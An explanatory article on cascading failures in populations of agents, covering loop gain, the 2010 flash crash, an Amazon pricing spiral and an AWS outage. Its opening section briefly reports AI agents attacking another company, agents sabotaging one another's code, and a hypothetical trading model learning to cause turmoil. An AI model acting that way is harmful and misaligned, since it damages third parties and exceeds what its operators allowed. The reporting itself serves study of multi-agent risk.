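# Cascading failures in large populations of interacting agents

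## How reasonable agents can produce a bad collective result

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence in which one agent's failure or choice triggers failures or choices by others. An agent is a program, person or firm that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a trader, a driver, a bank or the software that routes messages across the internet. In the cascades that economists, engineers and epidemiologists have studied, each agent often acts sensibly on what it can see, but the market crashes or the network jams anyway.

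AI agents have made the subject more pressing. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that takes actions with tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a model plus software that supplies tools, memory and ways to communicate. Companies now run these agents in swarms, in which many agents run at once and can affect one another. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. OpenAI used ten times as many to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours, according to Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The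 run cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Redwood Research found that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in one set of experiments in July 2026 attacked another company.

### Why testing one agent is not enough

Developers mostly test agents alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found almost no tests of groups of agents in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The exceptions were a simulated business contest and some basic tests in one Anthropic card.

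A group of agents can behave badly even when each agent behaves well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports a simple demonstration with two models, one trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Neither model was faulty on its own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

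Sometimes an individual agent has a bias that appears only after it interacts with others. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents meet in random pairs. Each agent picked a name, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Agents remembered their last five meetings and knew nothing of the wider group. In the version with two names, agents with no history picked either name about equally often, yet the populations settled on one far more often than the other. This happened because the agents' responses to their past meetings were biased. After one particular run of two failed meetings, an agent picked the letter M 85% of the time, but after the same run with the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with no history could not have revealed this bias.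 The models were old by 2026 standards, but the logic does not depend on their age.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that we can learn about crowds by studying single agents. Researchers can describe a social situation to a language model in a prompt and ask for its response as many times as they like, so they can measure how it reacts to others in a way that is impossible with people. The lopsidedness in the naming game, for example, could be measured in one agent once it was given the right history. The difficulty is knowing which histories to supply, and then working out what happens when many agents react to one another.

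That second problem exists because agents act on local information. A trader sees a price and a driver sees the car in front, and each responds without considering how the response affects everyone else. This is usually harmless because one agent's effect is tiny, but it becomes harmful when thousands of agents respond in the same way, or when each response becomes the information the next agent acts on.

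### Five routes to collective harm

The simplest way this happens is that agents react to one another. At a crowded party, each guest speaks up to be heard, the room gets louder, and everyone has to speak up again. This is a feedback loop, in which an action changes the conditions that prompted it. The best-known example among automated traders is the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop among three AI agents in an experiment. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, mistook the others' edits for sabotage, and began sabotaging them in return.

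Agents can also overuse something they share, such as a road, a fishery or a server. Each user gets the full benefit of its own use but bears only a small part of the harm. Anthropic gave a group of agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity, and the agents had no way to agree on turns. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Such overuse also happens outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that programs collecting training data for language models accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

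Copying others is often sensible, because they may know something. But an agent that copies others and discounts its own information stops contributing what it knows, so a large crowd can end up agreeing based on very little evidence. Economists call this herding. Anthropic tested something close to it by dividing facts among four agents so that the facts they shared pointed to the wrong choice, while facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the best model did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the others between 17% and 36%.

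Agents that share a flaw can make the same mistake without any contact. When 30 copies of one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Copies can repeat a bad decision just as easily. A shared flaw can also make the overuse of resources worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes groups of four agents drawing on a resource that could serve two. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the resource, three or more would have used it together 31.25% of the time. Groups of small models overloaded it 53.8% of the time and groups of large models 72.5%. The difference between small and large models may not be due to size, since the 43 runs varied several other things as well.

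The gap between both groups and the coin is harder to explain away. It most likely exists because similar models reason alike and arrive together.

Contagion, in which a fault passes from one agent to the next, can occur wherever one agent's output becomes another's input. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should concentrate on local interactions of this kind. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was roughly 6% per rewrite, which a tester who checked only one rewrite might well accept.

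### Loop gain

How far a chain of reactions goes depends largely on one number. The loop gain, g, is the size of the disturbance that returns after one trip round a feedback loop, divided by the size that set out. Suppose a fund sells $10 million of shares, the price dips, and the dip prompts other traders to sell $5 million. Then g is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, the $5 million prompts a further $2.5 million, then $1.25 million, and so on. Write D for the first disturbance and T for the total:

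T = D + gD + g²D + g³D + …

Everything after the first term is just g times the whole series, so T = D + gT, which rearranges to

T = D / (1 − g).

With g = 0.5, the $10 million sale leads to $20 million of selling in all. With g = 0.9, it leads to $100 million. The total climbs steeply as g nears 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about a ninth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. The disturbance also lasts longer when g is higher. The selling in each round falls below 1% of its original size after 7 rounds at g = 0.5, and after 44 rounds at g = 0.9.

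At g = 1 the formula breaks down, because each echo is as large as the original $10 million sale and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each echo is larger than the one before. With g = 1.1, the tenth is 2.6 times the original sale and the fiftieth is 117 times. In a real loop, the gain eventually falls back below 1 because traders run out of shares, a server runs out of memory, or somebody shuts the system down, but the damage may already be done by then.

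The same arithmetic explains why a test of one agent can mislead. Suppose a trading program answers any sale by selling 1% as much itself. Alone in a market, it turns a $10 million sale into $10.1 million, which would probably not worry a tester. But if 50 identical copies join the market and their responses simply add up, the gain is 0.5. With 90 copies it is 0.9, and with 100 it is 1. The mix of programs also matters. If half of the 100 programs bought on a dip as much as the other half sold, the gain would be zero.

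This crude model assumes that the gain is constant and that newcomers add to the selling without adding to the money available to absorb it. Real markets can violate both assumptions, in either direction. But the model is enough to show that a harmless response can become harmful when many agents share it.

### Tight coupling and delay

The formula includes the number of rounds but not how long they take. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, popularized the idea of tightly coupled systems, which have little slack or time between steps. Slack can be spare stock, spare capacity or a second supplier. A late delivery disrupts a factory whose parts arrive an hour before use, but not one that keeps a month's supply.

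People need time to notice a disturbance and step in. At g = 1.1, a disturbance doubles in a little over seven rounds, which gives them about a week if a round takes a day but only about seven seconds if a round takes a second. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make disturbances spread faster, since agents act quickly, developers can copy them cheaply, and their general abilities let them connect to far more things than older software could. Competition also pushes firms toward speed, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't.

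Slowing down does not help everywhere, because delay can ruin feedback loops that correct a disturbance instead of enlarging it, as a thermostat does. For example, a program might keep 500 jobs waiting at a machine by adding or withholding enough jobs each minute to cancel any error it detects. If the queue jumps to 600 and the program detects this immediately, the queue is back at 500 a minute later.

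Now suppose the reading is one minute old. For the first minute the program still reads 500 and does nothing. Then it reads 600 and withholds 100 jobs, which brings the queue down to 500. But its next reading is the old 600, so it withholds another 100 and the queue drops to 400. The queue's length each minute is 600, 600, 500, 400, 400, 500, 600, and the cycle repeats forever. The response is the right size and in the right direction, but it arrives after the problem has gone.

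The swings die away if the program cancels only half of the error it sees, and if it cancels a quarter or less, the queue settles without overshooting. If it cancels more than the whole error, the swings grow. A group of programs can do this unintentionally. If two programs each cancel the full error without accounting for the other, together they cancel it twice.

### How Hammond and colleagues classify the dangers

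Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers first by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together, like the two drivers. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should not, as when rival sellers fix prices. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can operate more or less regardless of what the agents want: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that belong to the group and to none of its members) and multi-agent security. Two of the seven bear most directly on cascades. "Destabilising dynamics" covers systems that adapt in response to one another, including feedback loops and sudden shifts of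 behaviour. "Network effects" covers large changes in a whole network that follow from small changes in its members or links, including errors that spread and failures that strike many copies of one model together. Overuse of a shared resource counts as conflict, while imitation has no category of its own. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, Hammond wrote that most of these dynamics had yet to emerge. Eighteen months later, Anderson was able to match several of the warnings to real incidents. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a catalogue cannot establish how many agents a given failure requires, whether it depends on their acting in turn or all at once, or whether a modest change to the rules would prevent it.

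## The flash crash of 2010 and trading too fast for people

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. No news explained either movement. Researchers have studied the flash crash closely, partly because exchanges keep detailed records. But nobody can rerun the afternoon, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016), and researchers cannot see the code of the programs that were trading.

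### The market where it began

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading the shares of hundreds of companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $50,000, and the E-mini traded only on the electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago.

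An electronic exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell and the quantity at each price. Someone in a hurry to sell takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on. A market is liquid if large orders can go through without moving the price much, which requires plenty of waiting orders.

Orders for around 500 contracts were typically waiting at the best E-mini price that week, and prices were a quarter of an index point apart. If 500 were waiting at every price, a sale of 1,000 contracts would use up the orders at two prices and push the market down by about 0.05%. With only 50 at each price, the same sale would use up the orders at 20 prices and push it down by about half a percent.

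### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Traders were nervous that day about economic news from Europe, and buyers were already getting scarce by mid-afternoon. The standard account of what followed comes from a joint report that two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that autumn. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

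High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms run programs that buy and sell thousands of times a day and avoid holding large positions for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought other contracts. They bought E-minis, which were getting cheap, and sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

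High-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. There were few other buyers, so they increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato.

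By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting on the buy side of the book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could place, change and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares were still falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a violent price move, so that somebody could check the data and how much risk the firm was carrying. This was sensible for a single firm, but when many paused at once, the buyers disappeared. Some shares sold at stub quotes, absurdly low offers to buy that firms posted only to satisfy a duty to quote some price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49,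 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share because firms had also posted absurdly high offers to sell.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the orders came from ordinary savers. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop, and most shares were trading normally.

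### How volume drove the selling

Tying sales to volume is usually reasonable, because heavy trading tends to mean many buyers, and a seller who keeps to a small share of the trading is unlikely to overwhelm them. On May 6, heavy trading no longer meant many buyers. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*, a report by a futures industry body, gives E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 as ten times the average, yet the orders waiting on the buy side shrank during that half-hour. Volume counts how often contracts change hands, so it soared as high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, although hardly anyone wanted to keep them.

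Higher volume made the program sell faster, and its sales added to the volume. A rough loop gain is easy to work out. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands r more times in the same minute. The sale adds 1 + r contracts to volume, and a minute later the program sells an extra 9% of that amount:

g = 0.09 × (1 + r).

If nobody resells, the gain is 0.09 and the loop has little effect. The gain rises to 0.45 with four resales and to 0.9 with nine, which is enough to multiply the selling tenfold. It reaches 1 at just over ten resales. Nobody knows the value of r, because trading records do not show which trades prompted which others. But in those 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so a large value is at least plausible.

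Falling prices also triggered sales directly, because many investors leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Buyers tend to back away from a market that is falling for no known reason, so each further sale moves the price more.

The volume loop cannot fully explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the seller traded until 2:51, so it sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes, nearly three times as fast, while prices were rising. The loop was stronger during the recovery than during the crash, but by then buyers had returned.

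### How much blame the seller deserves

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit". He was probably right, but the possible culprits are not equally to blame.

The evidence against the large seller is the strongest. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in a study also titled *The Flash Crash*, had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Some were intermediaries, which buy and sell all day and end up holding little. Over the four days, their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold around 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to keep bought. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders took most of the difference, but the imbalance was still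 far more than the intermediaries were willing to hold.

CME Group defended the seller. In its reply to the regulators, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it stressed that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program ran. These figures are true, but judging the sale by trading volume was also the program's mistake. The sale should be compared with how many contracts other people were prepared to hold, and 75,000 was more than 12 times the most that intermediaries held at any point that week.

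The seller has a better defense, which is that it had sold 75,000 contracts once before without causing a crash. But according to the regulators, that sale took more than five hours, and the company used a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. An order of this size was dangerous on May 6 because the company sold it in about 20 minutes, in a market already short of buyers.

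Aldrich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simulation. Their model has two high-frequency traders with similar strategies and a third agent that represents everyone else. Crashes become more likely as high-frequency traders who accept other people's offers increase relative to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. Once the slower investors leave, prices can move sharply for a short time without any news. The model shows that the process the regulators described could produce a crash like the real one, but not that it did, and other models might fit just as well.

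### The high-frequency traders

After the crash, many people suspected that high-frequency traders had panicked or stopped trading. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this on the 16 most active intermediary accounts, which they labelled High Frequency Traders. They measured how each second's change in the group's holdings related to price changes in that second and the 20 before it. This relationship stayed much the same while prices fell on May 6, but it changed for the slower intermediaries, which the researchers called Market Makers.

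The fastest traders seem to have traded as they always did, and this may have been the problem. On a normal day, a firm selling 2,000 contracts finds plenty of buyers. When high-frequency traders sold that many shortly before the pause, prices dropped sharply. *The Flash Crash* (2011), a draft of the paper, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version is more reserved. Both versions are consistent with the same trading being harmless one day and harmful the next.

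The finding has two weaknesses. The data include only completed trades, not orders that were cancelled or never filled, so they cannot show whether high-frequency traders were withdrawing their offers to buy. That would be the most useful thing to know about a crash caused by a lack of buyers. The test also averages over 13 minutes of falling prices, so it could miss a change confined to the last few seconds.

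High-frequency trading explains why the E-mini looked easier to sell than it was, and why contracts bought at 2:40 were for sale again at 2:43. It does less to explain why the crash happened on May 6, because the same accounts had been trading the same way all week.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from his home. The CFTC alleged that his manipulation of the E-mini had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The main charge was spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's software placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so they were unlikely to be filled.

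For more than two hours on May 6, these orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini book, according to the criminal complaint against Sarao. He also placed 135 other large sell orders, for about 32,000 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them. The timing does not fit the prosecution's theory well, because the long run of layered orders ended at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steep fall began, although the other large orders continued until 2:45.

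Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like these move prices. Using data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, they compared the balance of waiting buy and sell orders with the price change over the next five seconds. Sarao typically added 2,400 contracts, between the fourth and seventh prices from the market. They estimated that this many extra sell orders would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the market fell by about 500 basis points during the crash. The estimated effect was no longer statistically significant when they left May 6 out of the data. Waiting sell orders had outweighed buy orders in much the same way on several days in late April and early May, without a crash.

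An average over ordinary days might understate what spoofing does in a fragile market. Sarao could have helped drive buyers away if some programs stopped buying in response to orders deep in the book, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. But the CFTC's complaint alleges that he used the same system, with breaks, from 2010 until 2015, and the crash of May 6 did not recur in that time.

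Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and he admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint as part of a proposed settlement the agency announced in 2016. No trial tested whether he caused the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail, after prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He clearly manipulated the market, but his trading is the weakest of the proposed explanations for the crash.

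### Whether five seconds were enough

CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with the recovery, saying it gave traders time to supply the orders the market needed. The timing fits, since prices had been falling steeply until the pause and began to rise almost immediately afterward. Five seconds is also a long time for a trading program. Orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey started to respond 7 or 8 milliseconds after E-mini prices changed in Chicago, so the pause was more than 600 times as long as that delay.

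But Aldrich and colleagues found that the pause did not restore normal trading between the two markets. For about eight minutes afterward, orders for SPY showed no detectable response to the E-mini. For around three of those minutes, buyers paid extra for SPY, at times the equivalent of five index points or more. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap within moments. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits after buying E-minis as prices fell, and that new arbitrageurs took several minutes to arrive.

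Aldrich and colleagues also noticed a fault in the public data feed. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades arrived later and later, so anyone relying on the feed saw old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark the late reports as delayed, and the recovery started at about the same time. Traders may have left because they could not trust the prices and returned when they could tell which ones were stale. It is also possible that the rush of trading caused the delays and they affected nobody's decisions. The team called the evidence tenuous, and the pause remains the simpler explanation. Regulators have since added broader halts for single shares and the whole market, which a later section covers.

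### Crashes that last less than a second

During the flash crash, people at Waddell & Reed had time to act and could have switched off the program at any time during the 13 minutes before the pause. Much shorter crashes happen in single shares. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of a paper published the next year, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, more than a dozen per trading day. They counted each case in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half.

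Johnson and colleagues chose this range because it spans the limit of human reaction time. A chess grandmaster, they noted, needs about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. Crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds, and spikes shorter than about 950, were far more common than longer ones, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market has a slower phase, in which people and machines trade together, and a faster phase, in which only machines trade.

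Their explanation is that machines at this speed crowd into a few strategies. Suppose a program looks only at whether each of the last m price moves was up or down. There are 2^m possible histories, and a strategy specifies "buy" or "sell" for each one. That allows 2^(2^m) strategies, but most are near-copies of others, and only about 2^(m+1) differ in any important way. A program with a few milliseconds to act can use very little information, so m is small. With m = 3, there are only about 16 distinct strategies, so 1,000 programs would average about 62 per strategy.

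This matters because independent decisions mostly cancel out. If 1,000 traders each tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, the typical gap between buyers and sellers would be about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the traders were split into 16 equal blocks and each block shared one coin toss, the typical gap would be 250. The market would be about eight times as volatile, even though no trader had become more aggressive. People have more varied information and more time to think than high-speed trading programs do, so they use many more strategies and their errors tend to cancel out.

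Johnson and colleagues had only price data. They could not see who had placed the orders or why, so they had no direct evidence of crowding. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon examined such events in the four most volatile months of the same period and proposed a more mundane explanation involving the American rules for routing orders.

Shares in the United States trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules generally forbid an exchange to fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, however. A trader in a hurry can mark an order as an intermarket sweep order to tell the exchange that the trader has dealt with the better prices elsewhere and that it can fill the order immediately. The exchange can then fill the order at successively worse prices in its own book. If only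 a few shares are waiting at each price, one large order can change the price ten times in a few milliseconds.

Golub and colleagues blamed most of the events on aggressive use of these orders. If they are right, many of the 18,520 events were not cascades, since a single trader could produce one without anyone else reacting. That would also help explain why the shortest events were so common, because a sweep ends almost as soon as it starts. Golub and colleagues have the better evidence about individual events, but crowding might still help explain why so few orders were waiting.

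More recent work also points to a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events in American shares across several years and found that liquidity played the dominant role in all of them. The events followed a similar course each year, but prices recovered to varying degrees, which the researchers attributed to the mood of the market.

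### Races measured in microseconds

Trading firms spend heavily to be slightly faster than one another. Light takes just under 4 milliseconds to travel between the Chicago and New Jersey exchanges. Aldrich and colleagues found that by August 2011 the fastest reaction in New Jersey to a price change in Chicago had fallen to between 4 and 7 milliseconds, after companies opened a more direct fiber-optic cable and then chains of microwave towers.

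A few milliseconds are valuable because prices in different markets do not change at the same time. When the E-mini rises, the first firm to notice can buy SPY at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer, a practice known as sniping. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of sniping within the E-mini market. High-frequency traders normally accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted a seller's price, but for 58% of it just before the price rose.

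Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill observed these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message from 43 trading days in 2015. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, because a failed attempt to trade leaves no trace in the order book, but this record also includes attempts to buy, sell or cancel that arrived too late. Each of the largest British shares had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses.

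The typical prize was only about half of the smallest possible price step, but races across the world's stock markets were worth roughly $5 billion a year in total. The money comes from whoever posted the stale price, and traders who expect to lose races protect themselves by offering worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Frequent batch auctions, which a later section describes, are one way to end them.

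London had hundreds of races per stock every day without collapsing, so this evidence doesn't show that races cause crashes, but they do pose an indirect danger. At this speed, a firm's staff can only set limits beforehand and switch the program off afterward. Racing also makes it more expensive to leave orders waiting in the book, and a shortage of waiting orders turned a large sale into a crash in 2010.

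### AI traders

Most of the programs in the flash crash followed rules that people had written, but financial authorities now expect more trading programs to learn their own rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, found that the share of patent applications on algorithmic trading with some AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. Investment funds that use AI to pick shares replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took well over a year. The IMF expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times and possibly faster and more volatile under stress, and it urged regulators to consider whether their trading halts and other safeguards need to change.

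Language models are too slow for the fastest trading. They usually need at least a second or so to write an answer, while a race in London was over in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. The AI in this part of the market uses smaller models built for the purpose. The section on agents that run on the same model covers language-model traders.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model trained on its own profits could learn that it earns more when markets are in turmoil, and begin to act in ways that make turmoil more likely, without anyone intending it. This differs from the 2010 crash, in which Waddell & Reed's program did damage because it took no account of price, and the company had nothing to gain from a crash. The committee described this behavior as a possibility and did not report a case. A case would be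 hard to recognize from trading records alone, since researchers have studied the records of the 2010 crash for more than a decade and still have not fully settled what happened.

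## Runaway loops outside finance: pricing bots, cloud servers and coding agents

Researchers can only guess at the loop gain of the flash crash, but they can calculate it exactly for a smaller episode that occurred on Amazon's website the following spring.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices climb and worked out why, as he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

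The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, both used software to set their prices. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

This is a loop gain of about 1.27, so prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate would bring the price to within $50 of its actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

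Nobody recorded where the spiral began. If bordeebook's price started at $134.97, the level it returned to afterward, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak was

n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 50.8,

or about seven weeks at one round a day. Starting from $35.54, it would have taken 57 rounds. In the seven-week version the price passes $1,000 in the ninth round, so the sellers let it run for another six weeks. Had the programs updated every second, the whole climb would have taken less than a minute.

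Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook did not own one and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would first have to buy a copy elsewhere, and the extra 27% would cover that. Such rules were common. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report on software that let sellers, for example, always price $1 below their rivals.

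If profnath's multiplier is a and bordeebook's is b, prices climb forever when ab is above 1, stay where they started when it is exactly 1, and shrink toward zero when it is below 1, unless a seller sets a minimum. With a at 0.9983, bordeebook could have added at most 0.17% to profnath's price without starting an upward spiral. With b at 1.270589, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% to prevent one.

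A gain below 1 does not guarantee a sensible price, however. If bordeebook had added a flat $25 instead of 27%, its price B would have settled where B = 0.9983B + 25, which gives B = 25 / 0.0017, or about $14,700. The price would have ended up that high because the gain is so close to 1, though it would have taken more than a year to get halfway there. An upper limit on the price would have been a better safeguard, and neither program seems to have had one.

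According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), profnath eventually noticed the spiral. On April 19 its price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, exactly its usual multiple of profnath's price. The spiral did little harm because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

### How an Amazon database lost its address

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, had a much more serious failure on October 19 and 20, 2025. It lasted about fourteen and a half hours and affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region (InfoQ, 2025).

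AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The list of machines behind DynamoDB's name changes constantly, so software maintains it. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic to the machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

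Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list of addresses, the Planner wrote many newer plans and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.

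Meanwhile, the second Enactor had begun its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the slow Enactor's plan, which was now in force, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it manually.

This first failure occurred when two programs, each performing its normal task with stale information, conflicted with each other. Feedback loops began only when the other systems tried to recover.

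### Failures that outlast their cause

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after they vanished. But customers still could not start new virtual servers on EC2, the AWS service that rents them out.

The software that manages EC2's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one and has to check in with it every few minutes. These checks rely on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the software made no progress even though the original fault was gone.

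Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the shock passes. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that the system's output stays low even after demand falls, which would end an ordinary overload.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The program that forwards customers' requests resends each one every four steps until it gets an answer. The system soon recovered from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

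Rough arithmetic explains the difference. The server can handle 35 requests per step, so it needs four steps to clear a queue of 140. If the queue stays longer than that, every new request waits more than four steps and is sent at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, more than it can handle, and wastes much of its capacity on duplicates. The same server with the same demand can therefore work well or fail indefinitely, depending on how long the queue was when the surge ended.

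Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the parts interact. Resending unanswered requests and answering requests as they arrive are each sensible, but together they can keep the system overloaded. The usual emergency response is to turn some customers away. In their example, making the program wait longer after each failed attempt would prevent the failure, but they preferred to have the server handle first-time requests before repeats, which avoids the extra waiting.

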